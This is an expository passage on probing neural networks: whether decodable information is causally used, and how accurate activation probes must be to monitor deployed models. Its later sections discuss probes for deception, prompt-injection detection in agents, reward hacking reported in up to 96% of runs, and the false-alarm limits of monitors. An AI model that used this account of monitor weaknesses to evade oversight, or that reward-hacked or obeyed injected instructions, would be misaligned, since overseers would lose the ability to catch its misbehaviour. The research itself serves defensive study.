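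Successfully decoding a variable from a brain area is evidence that the area uses it, though not conclusive evidence. If the area uses the variable, a suitable decoder should usually be able to read it, so a success makes use more likely. How much more likely depends on how often decoders succeed in areas that do not use the variable. Suppose decoding succeeds in 95% of areas that use a variable and 80% of areas that do not. A success then multiplies the odds of use by only about 1.2. If the second figure were 20%, a success would multiply the odds by almost 5.

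This reply is a reason to prefer tests that unused or accidental signals are unlikely to pass. Shin describes one in which researchers train a decoder on responses to illusory contours, the edges people see where none exist, and test it on responses to real edges. A decoder that had learned an incidental difference between the training images would probably fail. Passing would show that the two kinds of edge share a code, but not that the animal's behaviour depends on it.

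## Whether artificial networks use what probes decode

A neuroscientist can test whether behaviour depends on a signal by silencing a brain area or stimulating some of its neurons. But these methods rarely change only one direction in activity space, and an animal is never in exactly the same state twice. In an artificial network, a researcher can change any number in any activation and rerun the rest of the computation. Because the network is deterministic, any difference in the output beyond rounding error comes from that change.

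Researchers mostly use three interventions. To remove a direction v of length 1, they subtract the activation's component along it:

h → h − (vᵀh)v

Researchers steer a network by replacing an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. To patch an activation, they run the network on two inputs and copy the activation of one token at one layer from the first run into the second. If the second run's output moves towards the first's, the copied activation influences the output.

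Each intervention can mislead. Removing a direction that a network uses may have no effect if the network has another copy of the information. Suppose a later unit takes the larger of two copies of a concept, each equal to 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Removing either copy alone never changes the unit's value, although that value depends entirely on the concept. Steering shows how later layers respond to a change in the activation, but a large change can produce activations that no ordinary input would. Patching uses only values from real inputs, but it copies everything else in the activation along with the concept.

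### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property to perform a task, removing the property should harm its performance. They tested this on BERT's ability to predict words, using six linguistic properties. They removed each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). In this procedure, they trained a linear classifier for the property, projected the activations to remove the information it used, and trained a new classifier on the result. They repeated this until a new classifier did barely better than always choosing the most common label.

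As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Parts of speech, fine | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
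| Names of people, places etc. | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Starts of phrases | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Ends of phrases | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, yet removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal, though six is too few to measure a correlation well.

The result for phrases also depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict. In this experiment it could, so it needed little grammatical information. When the word was hidden, as it is in training, BERT's accuracy was 58% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

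The large effects are harder to interpret. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, whatever those directions represent. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. This time, INLP needed even more directions for the first two, and removing random directions did more damage than INLP did. For those properties, the method could not show that BERT used the information.

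INLP needs so many rounds partly because it removes filters rather than patterns, which leaves some of the difference between class means. Mean projection removes the differences between means directly, using one direction per class. LEACE, a more elaborate method, provably removes all linear information about the concept. Removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy to 79% with mean projection and 87% with LEACE, while removing 41 random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT's final layer does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points rather than 87.

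Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the model the correct labels and retrained its output layer to check whether each method had removed other useful information. Accuracy recovered to 97% after mean projection but only to 87% after INLP, so INLP had removed some of that information.

Even a perfect linear removal of a concept leaves intact any nonlinear code for it and any copies at other tokens. The effect of removal also depends on the layer. *LEACE* (2023) reports that removing part-of-speech information had most of its effect at layer 11 of the language model, although earlier work had found that part-of-speech probes did best at earlier layers.

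### Counting shapes and matching brackets

Patching activations at every layer can show when a network uses a piece of information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes. The network has one token for each image patch, plus a CLS token that collects information about the whole image for the final classification.

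Huang and Chang ran a model on an image with shapes A and B and on a copy of the image without B, then copied the activation for A from the first run into the second. A looks the same in both images, so this should make no difference if A's token contains information only about A. In the middle layers, it changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, even though linear probes could not decode the count accurately from object tokens at that depth. In the final layers, probes on object tokens were over 90% accurate, but copying those tokens' activations no longer had any effect.

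Probes could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the prediction only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention gradually moves the count from the object tokens to the CLS token. A count that appears in an object token after this transfer cannot affect the output. The count in the middle-layer CLS token may still be useful even if a patch there fails, because later attention steps can overwrite the patch with new information from the object tokens.

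The evidence that networks use information that probes decode poorly is weaker. The probes had only 750 training images for activations with 768 dimensions, so some may have had too little data. Patching also doesn't show that the influential content was a count. When Huang and Chang patched a rectangle's token from an image of three shapes into an image of the rectangle alone, the prediction rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The token may have contained something vaguer, such as the presence of other shapes, which a probe for the exact number would decode poorly.

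In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, a task in which they knew what the network had to compute. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could decode each position's nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nested structure.

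In the harder versions of the task, the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the directions it used did not lower the model's accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 points, compared with about one point for blocking a random connection.

Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes and found that depth and distance both help to direct it, so the model does use them at some point. It may use them at one step and still have them in its activations at the next, where a probe can find them but nothing depends on them. A claim that a network doesn't use some information therefore has to specify the layer and the token.

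The same caution applies to larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes on the full activations of Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model, reached their maximum accuracy at every layer, but steering had its largest effect at layer 5.

### A truth probe taken apart

These experiments ask whether a layer or token matters. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a single probe matter. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging statements true or false, and took a truth direction w that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder then split the activations into 16,384 features. If feature i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

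wᵀh ≈ f₁(wᵀd₁) + f₂(wᵀd₂) + …

They ranked the features once by wᵀdᵢ, a feature's alignment with the probe, and once by the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with the feature's activation. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would produce fewer than one. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

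| Removed from the activation | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features contributing most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the features high in both rankings did, but changed half as many of the model's answers.

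The table also contains evidence for a closer link. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers, so the direction affects the output. Removing features chosen for their actual contribution, which depends on activation as well as alignment, changed almost as many answers and moved the probe's score the most. The probe's weights alone did not identify the important features. Removing the aligned features shortened the activation more than removing the features high in both rankings did, so the aligned features were not simply inactive.

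Logistic regression would have made the weights even harder to interpret. When Tiwari and colleagues varied the strength of its penalty, the overlap between the top 30 features at different strengths fell as low as 0.07 because the features were redundant. They therefore used a direction that doesn't require choosing a penalty strength.

The removals did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model.

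### Similar accuracy, different control

A direction can be equally easy to decode in two models but have very different effects. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies such as Paris, France, Western Europe and Europe. They used a linear map to approximate how a model gets from its activation for "Paris" to its activation for "France", then inverted the map to obtain a direction for "part of France".

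To measure decodability, they checked whether the correct parent's direction had the largest dot product with the activation. To measure control, they subtracted "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" at every layer, added "part of Germany", and checked whether the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The hierarchies covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

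| Model | Parent decoded, all five domains | Steering succeeded, all five | Parent decoded, organisms | Steering succeeded, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 57% | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 49% | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82% | 41% | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 30% | 80% | 12% |

For organisms, decoding worked slightly better in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering succeeded less than a quarter as often. Steering with random directions of the same size almost never worked, succeeding 0.14% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B.

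Sakata and colleagues also found that a linear map fitted to one kind of hierarchy could often decode another, but directions from the map were much less effective for steering across domains. Apparently, some of the signal that helps a probe is common to all hierarchies, while the signal that affects predictions is more specific.

Where steering worked, it sometimes also changed the model's related answers. After steering changed the country of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also placed the city in Northern Africa and in Africa, although the steering targeted only the country. When the new country was on another continent, the predicted continent changed with it in 63% of cases. These consistent changes are better evidence that the model uses the decoded information than a change in one word would be.

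A low steering score does not prove that Qwen3 14B ignores the hierarchy. The researchers included only relations that the model already answered correctly, and it may get those answers from nonlinear information or from directions that the linear approximation missed.

### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

The gap between decoding and use is easiest to see when a model makes mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B to assess 400 medical messages, 144 of which described a hazard. The model caught 45% of the hazards and raised false alarms on 16% of the harmless messages. A linear probe on its activations separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.982. If the probe's scores were Gaussian, it would catch about 97% of the hazards at the same false alarm rate as the model.

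However, doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that recognised only the source of a message would catch 92% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 27%, giving an AUROC of 0.83. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from writing style, which would not help the model assess danger.

Suppose a probe does decode the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. It is tempting to conclude that the model had the information and lost it before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why this doesn't follow. Let Z be the right answer, R the final activation, S the scores (logits) that the model computes from R for each possible answer, and Ẑ the answer with the highest score. Write H(Z | R) for the uncertainty about Z that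 remains once R is known. Each step can only lose information, so

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

The information that R contains about Z beyond what S contains is

I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R)

By definition, the last term would be H(Z | R, S). But the model computes S from R, so R already determines S, and H(Z | R, S) equals H(Z | R). The identity gives the amount of information about Z lost between the final activation and the scores. Comparing a probe with the model's answer measures a different gap, because the answer keeps only the highest-scoring option.

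The counterexample has two equally common answers, 0 and 1. The final activation is R = Z, and the scores are S = (0, Z − 2).

| Right answer Z | Activation R | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong half of the time, and a probe on R is right on every error. The second score also reveals Z exactly. H(Z | R) and H(Z | S) are both zero, but H(Z | Ẑ) is one bit, so the information about Z is lost only when the model compares its scores to choose an answer. Adding 1.5 to the second score would correct every answer.

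To look for a real loss of information, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the final activations of Pythia-1.4B and another on its scores. The prompts paired names with tasks, and the model had to recall the task for one name. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the two decoders had almost identical log loss.

This is only weak evidence that nothing was lost. The decoder of activations was right on 14% of these questions and the decoder of scores on 18%, but choosing at random among the six tasks in the prompt would be right 17% of the time. The decoders had only about 20 training examples per task, and the test prompts were worded differently, so neither decoder had learned enough to reveal a modest loss.

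Another of their experiments gives clearer support. Six models had to track the value of a variable through a Python program. When a model was wrong, a probe recovered the right value far more often than chance, but it did not do better than the model's own scores for any of the six. Resampling the model's answers is a simpler check. Sadeghi and Becker separately classify errors where the model's first answer is wrong but at least one of five sampled answers is right. For these errors, the correct answer has evidently reached the output distribution.

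### Repairing answers with a probe

If an activation contains the right answer, a probe might help the model give it. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested this on the same kind of recall task. Each prompt paired names with one-word tasks, then added distracting text and a question about one name. The pairs were new each time, so the model could not rely on facts from its training.

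Each prompt in the main experiment contained eight pairs. In the cases that models got wrong, a linear probe found the right task about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight. When the researchers asked about a different name from the same list, the probe's answer usually changed to match, at least in the models that were better at the task. The probe was therefore not just picking out a recent or prominent word.

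For the repair, they used six pairs. Let e be the model's answer and ĉ the probe's, with average activations μₑ and μ_ĉ. They changed the activation at the end of the question to

h + α‖h‖ · (μ_ĉ − μₑ)/‖μ_ĉ − μₑ‖

with α = 0.5, so the push was half as long as the activation itself. When the probe and model agreed, they left the activation alone. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 17 points on average.

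| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired, probe's answer as target | Correct answer as target | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 94% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 88% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 54% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 94% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 18% | 2% |
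| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 100% | 18% |

Two problems limited the repair. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a push towards the correct answer nearly always worked, so the main problem was that the probe often chose the wrong target. In DeepSeek-Coder, even a push towards the correct target repaired only 18% of errors, so the push had little control over the output. The repair also made 3% to 36% of the previously correct answers wrong.

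A successful repair does not show that the model normally uses the same direction, because a strong push towards a word can produce that word whatever caused the original mistake. Ravulapalli and colleagues also found that the output was at least as sensitive to the relevant direction when the model was wrong as when it was right, so later layers had not stopped responding to it. The cause of the errors remains unknown.

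### Detection without correction

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked seven models (117 million to 7 billion parameters) 500 trivia questions each and trained linear probes to predict which answers would be wrong, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.73. They then steered each model, at six strengths, along the difference between its mean activations for right and wrong answers, but this corrected none of the wrong answers in any model.

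The choice of layer alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. Both studies changed a single token at a single layer, just before the answer, and Roy and colleagues got the same result at the final layer. But layer does matter within the recall task. When Ravulapalli and colleagues repeated the repair at a fixed site on four smaller models, even the correct target repaired only 13% to 38% of errors.

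The studies differ more fundamentally in what their directions specify. A probe that classifies answers as right or wrong gives at most one bit. Choosing among six tasks takes up to 2.6 bits, and naming the author of a book takes many more. A push towards "correct" does not specify which name to produce, whereas the push in the recall task is towards a particular word selected by the probe.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested steering on an early version of Pythia-1.4B, saved after 8,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Steering towards the correct answer repaired 80% of errors, while steering towards the probe's answer repaired only 19%. Both interventions used the same layer, strength and method of constructing the direction, so only the target differed.

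Other attempts to steer towards correctness have also failed, so the failure is less likely to be due to a peculiarity of Roy and colleagues' method. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing the direction, including the probe's weights, the difference of means and three trained adapters. None consistently raised accuracy, though the tests were small. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) decoded correctness from all six code-writing models it tested, but steering gave no reliable gain. It proposes targeting particular errors and their repairs instead. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites another study in which steering along a correctness probe did not reliably help.

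The tasks also differ in whether the model has the answer. In the recall task, the prompt always contains it. In the trivia study, the smallest model, GPT-2 Small, answered only 13% of questions correctly, and pushing along a single direction cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, since the largest model answered 64% correctly and presumably came close on some of the rest.

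The exact zero is also puzzling because Roy and colleagues report no corrections even when the model sampled its answers at random, and sampling alone usually turns some wrong answers into right ones. Their intervention or their scoring may have missed changes that did occur. Random pushes are also more likely to succeed in the recall task, which has only six possible answers.

The medical study falls between the two. A hazard is either present or absent, so one bit can specify the correct judgement. Basu and colleagues steered Qwen along the difference between hazards it had caught and those it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of 65 correct detections. Weaker steering gave no net gain, and three other methods did no better, including one that changed sparse autoencoder features and had no effect on any answer. A suitable target therefore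 seems necessary for reliable correction, but not sufficient.

No study has yet tried both kinds of steering on the same questions. A study could give each trivia question six possible answers, train a probe to choose among them, and compare steering towards the probe's choice with steering towards "correct". If only steering towards the probe's choice worked, the steering target would explain most of the difference. If both failed on questions that the model sometimes answers correctly when resampled, it would be more likely that recalled facts are harder to steer than words from the prompt.

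## How accurate a monitoring probe must be

A probe can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. Developers want probes to monitor deployed models and raise an alarm when activations suggest that something is wrong, and a reliable correlation is enough for that. The usual alternative is to read what a model writes, including any reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team worries that this will work less well in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal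 monitoring, followed by a reviewer model, further automated investigation and, finally, people.

### Rare events and false alarms

Raising a probe's threshold prevents some false alarms but makes the probe miss more real cases. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of real cases caught against the share of harmless inputs that set off an alarm, at every threshold. The AUROC is the area under this curve, so it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including rates of 20% or 50% that few operators would accept.

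If scores are Gaussian with the same spread in both classes, the share of harmful inputs caught is Φ(d′ − z), where d′ is the distance between the average harmful and harmless scores and z is the threshold's distance above the average harmless score, both in standard deviations. A false alarm rate of one per 1,000 harmless inputs requires a z of 3.09.

| d′ | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Caught at 0.1% |
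|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Even one false alarm per 1,000 may be too many if harmful inputs are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are harmful (the base rate), D the share of these that the probe catches, and F the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

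πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are harmful. With F at 0.1%, a probe with a d′ of 2 catches 14 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The next table gives the share of alarms that are real at this and other base rates.

| Base rate | d′ = 2 | d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 94% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 58% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4% | 7.6% |

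A probe would need a d′ of about 4.6 and an AUROC above 0.999 to catch 80% of cases at the lowest base rate with half of its alarms real. The same probe can be far more informative in an investigation of a known incident, because transcripts from the incident have a much higher base rate than ordinary traffic. Lindsey mentions a growing need to find out why models misbehaved in particular incidents.

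An operator can tolerate more false alarms if each one only triggers a second check. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of requests to a larger model. A probe with a d′ of 2 that flags 8% of harmless inputs catches 72% of harmful ones. In the example with a million inputs, the second stage would receive 72 harmful inputs and about 80,000 harmless ones. It would have to clear 99.9% of the harmless ones for about half of its own alarms to be correct. It would not receive the 28 harmful inputs that the probe missed.

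### Choosing a threshold from limited data

Real scores need not be Gaussian, and an operator has to set the threshold using a limited number of harmless examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how much these problems can matter. One experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out the hidden instructions. The agent attempted each case ten times, and an alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case.

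A probe on the average activation over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.92, which corresponds to a d′ of 2. To keep false alarms to at most 5% of cases, Gao set the threshold at the second-highest score from 100 harmless calibration cases. None of the 38 successful attacks in the test set scored above it. Gaussian scores with the same AUROC would probably have produced several detections, so the highest harmless scores were unusually high compared with the attack scores.

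In another experiment, on detecting high-stakes user inputs, Gao combined activations with text features and reached an AUROC of 0.957. With the same 5% limit, this monitor caught 64% of cases. The main problem here was the threshold, which Gao set cautiously with only 69 harmless calibration examples. It produced false alarms on just 0.7% of harmless test inputs. The monitor did better than the Gaussian model, which predicts that only about 48% of cases would be caught at that AUROC and false-alarm rate.

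The number of harmless examples needed follows from a short argument. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest of m harmless scores. The true false-alarm rate exceeds F only if all m scores happened to miss the top share F of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − F)^m. Keeping this probability below 5% requires

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

This gives 59 examples for a false-alarm rate of 5% and about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Gao had 23 calibration examples for a web-browsing agent, too few to guarantee even a 10% rate with this confidence, although the probe's AUROC was 0.87. The guarantee also assumes that harmless inputs in deployment resemble the calibration examples. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to limit the false-alarm rate to 10% produced false alarms in 19% to 20% of test cases.

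False alarms also accumulate when a probe checks an agent at every step, as they did over the tokens of long prompts for some of the Gemini probes. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a task with 1,000 independent checks has a 63% chance of at least one. Checks on the same task are usually correlated, which makes the chance lower but hard to predict. Gao therefore recommends limiting the false alarm rate per task rather than per check.

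### Combining several probes

One way to improve a weak probe is to average its score with those of others. The saturation formula for correlated units applies here too, with probes in place of units. Suppose that N probes each have a d′ of 2, and that ρ is the correlation between any two probes' errors, meaning the deviations of their scores from the class average. The averaged score then has

d′² = 4N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

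The table gives the share of cases caught at one false alarm per 1,000.

| Probes averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% | 22% | 16% |
| 4 | 82% | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 75% | 35% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 92% | 40% | 20% |

If the probes have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, their combined d′ cannot exceed √8, or about 2.8, no matter how many are used. Two independent probes would reach the same value.

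The average of several linear probes on the same activation is also a linear probe on that activation, so its d′ cannot exceed the layer's. Averaging can still reduce errors that come from too little training data. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between the weights of ten probes, each trained on a different set of 500 examples, and argues that such probes are less likely to fail together. But probes with different weights can make the same errors. In the earlier example of two units with a correlation of 0.95, a probe on the first unit and a probe on the second have perpendicular weights, and their errors still have a correlation of 0.95.

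The benefit of using different tokens, layers or methods depends on what causes the errors. Interference from other concepts varies between tokens, so averaging over tokens should reduce it, provided the concept is readable at all of them. Neighbouring layers probably share most of their errors, because the residual stream carries much of each activation forward unchanged. Ambiguous inputs affect probes at every layer, and so does a misleading cue in the training data if all the probes learned from the same labels. A language model that reads the transcript may help more, because it did not learn from those labels.

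Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often probes on different language models make the same mistake. They trained truth probes on 15 models and counted how often two probes both accepted a false claim. If the probes accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their mistakes have correlation r, they both accept a share

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

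For difference-of-means probes, r averaged 0.28. On average, two probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with the 5.4% expected if their mistakes were independent. The correlation between the probes' scores is higher than r, because r depends only on whether each probe was right or wrong. If scores are Gaussian and each probe accepts 21% of false claims, an r of 0.28 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between scores. Even probes on different models may therefore be close to the 0.5 column in the table.

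Choosing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. Training two logistic regression probes on separate halves of the data lowered r by only 0.04. A better probe was more useful than a combination. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on both models' activations to find the false claims among those that two difference-of-means probes had accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82, while ordinary truth probes trained with logistic regression reached 0.90 on the same task.

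Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for different layers or tokens of one language model. The nearest evidence comes from *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), which uses probes to identify image generators adapted to produce harmful images. For all three architectures, the best combination of probes from several layers beat the best single-layer probe on every metric. The layers' errors were therefore not identical, but they could still have been strongly correlated.

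### Recent experiments with monitors

Gao's AgentDojo probe had to predict whether an agent would obey hidden instructions. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark for a task that is probably easier, detecting whether the latest material the agent has read contains such instructions. They trained linear probes on eight open models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. The training data covered eight combinations of task type, attack and agent instructions, and the main test used 16 combinations in which all three were new.

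The AUROC on this test ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. Dong and colleagues picked each model's layer by its score on the same test, so these figures are slightly too high. Probes for Qwen3-8B also transferred across benchmarks and languages, with an AUROC of 0.965 when trained on AgentDojo and tested on two other benchmarks, and 0.940 when trained in English and tested on a Chinese version. The largest differences between training and test data therefore did little harm to the ranking.

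The ranking does not show how well such a probe would detect rare attacks. About a quarter of the test examples for GLM-5.2, a typical model, contained an injection, far more than an agent should encounter in ordinary work. If the scores were Gaussian, AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 would correspond to catching between 17% and 42% of injections at one false alarm per 1,000 harmless examples. For two of the Qwen models, the description that best matched the probe's scores was that a tool's output contains a directive about how to respond, so such a probe might also react to a harmless email that asks for an answer by Friday.

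However, Dong and colleagues found a way to use the probes where false alarms did little harm. They inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the score passed a threshold.

| Qwen3-8B | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 47.2% | 65.6% |
| Warning at every step | 3.6% | 54.3% |
| Warning when the probe raised an alarm | 2.9% | 69.1% |

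The warning stopped most attacks with or without the probe. The probe mainly kept the warning from disrupting ordinary tasks. An occasional unnecessary warning does little damage, but a monitor that shut down the agent at every alarm would need a much lower false-alarm rate.

Base rates are very different for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs, across three open models and three benchmarks for agents. Goodfire found a direction for it by taking the difference of means on simple, artificial code examples. One text that strongly activated this direction was about computers built to do well only on speed tests, which suggests that the direction represents something broader than a coding habit. According to Goodfire, the resulting probes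 generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss.

When positive cases are this common, most alarms from even a modest probe are correct. At a base rate of 50%, 93% of the alarms from a probe with a d′ of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 5% would be correct. If only one run in 10,000 involved reward hacking, about 0.1% of the same probe's alarms would be correct at the same threshold. One use Goodfire proposes is finding broken training environments, where hacking may well be common and such a probe could be good enough. The high rates are also partly due to a broad definition of reward hacking, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution. A monitor for sabotage or theft would have to detect much rarer events.

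A monitor's score can also come largely from the text, which is why Garg compared probes with a text-only floor. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the monitor and model fixed and varied the conversation that produced the activations. In their main experiment, four models judged whether a forum poster was in the wrong, after a user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitors were more powerful than linear probes. Each was a set of small additions to the model's weights, active only after the conversation, that could read stored activations throughout the network.

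Oldfield and colleagues trained and tested a separate monitor for each version of the conversation, always using labels from the original one.

| Source of the prediction | AUROC, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same conversation with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same text repackaged as a single message | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.87–0.91 |
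| Original model's margin between the two answers, without a monitor | 0.92–0.96 |

The original activations gave the best average result for every model, but they beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. Most of what these monitors detect is therefore available from a model that processes the same text in a different format. The lead was often larger on posts where paraphrasing changed the answer the model gave without the hint. On these posts, the margin between the two answers was a much worse predictor, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on other posts, so the original activations must contain useful information beyond the model's confidence in its answer.

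A 0.01 lead in AUROC is a small average difference but could matter for rare events. If scores are Gaussian, increasing the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.97 would raise the share of cases caught from 27% to 33% at one false alarm per 1,000.
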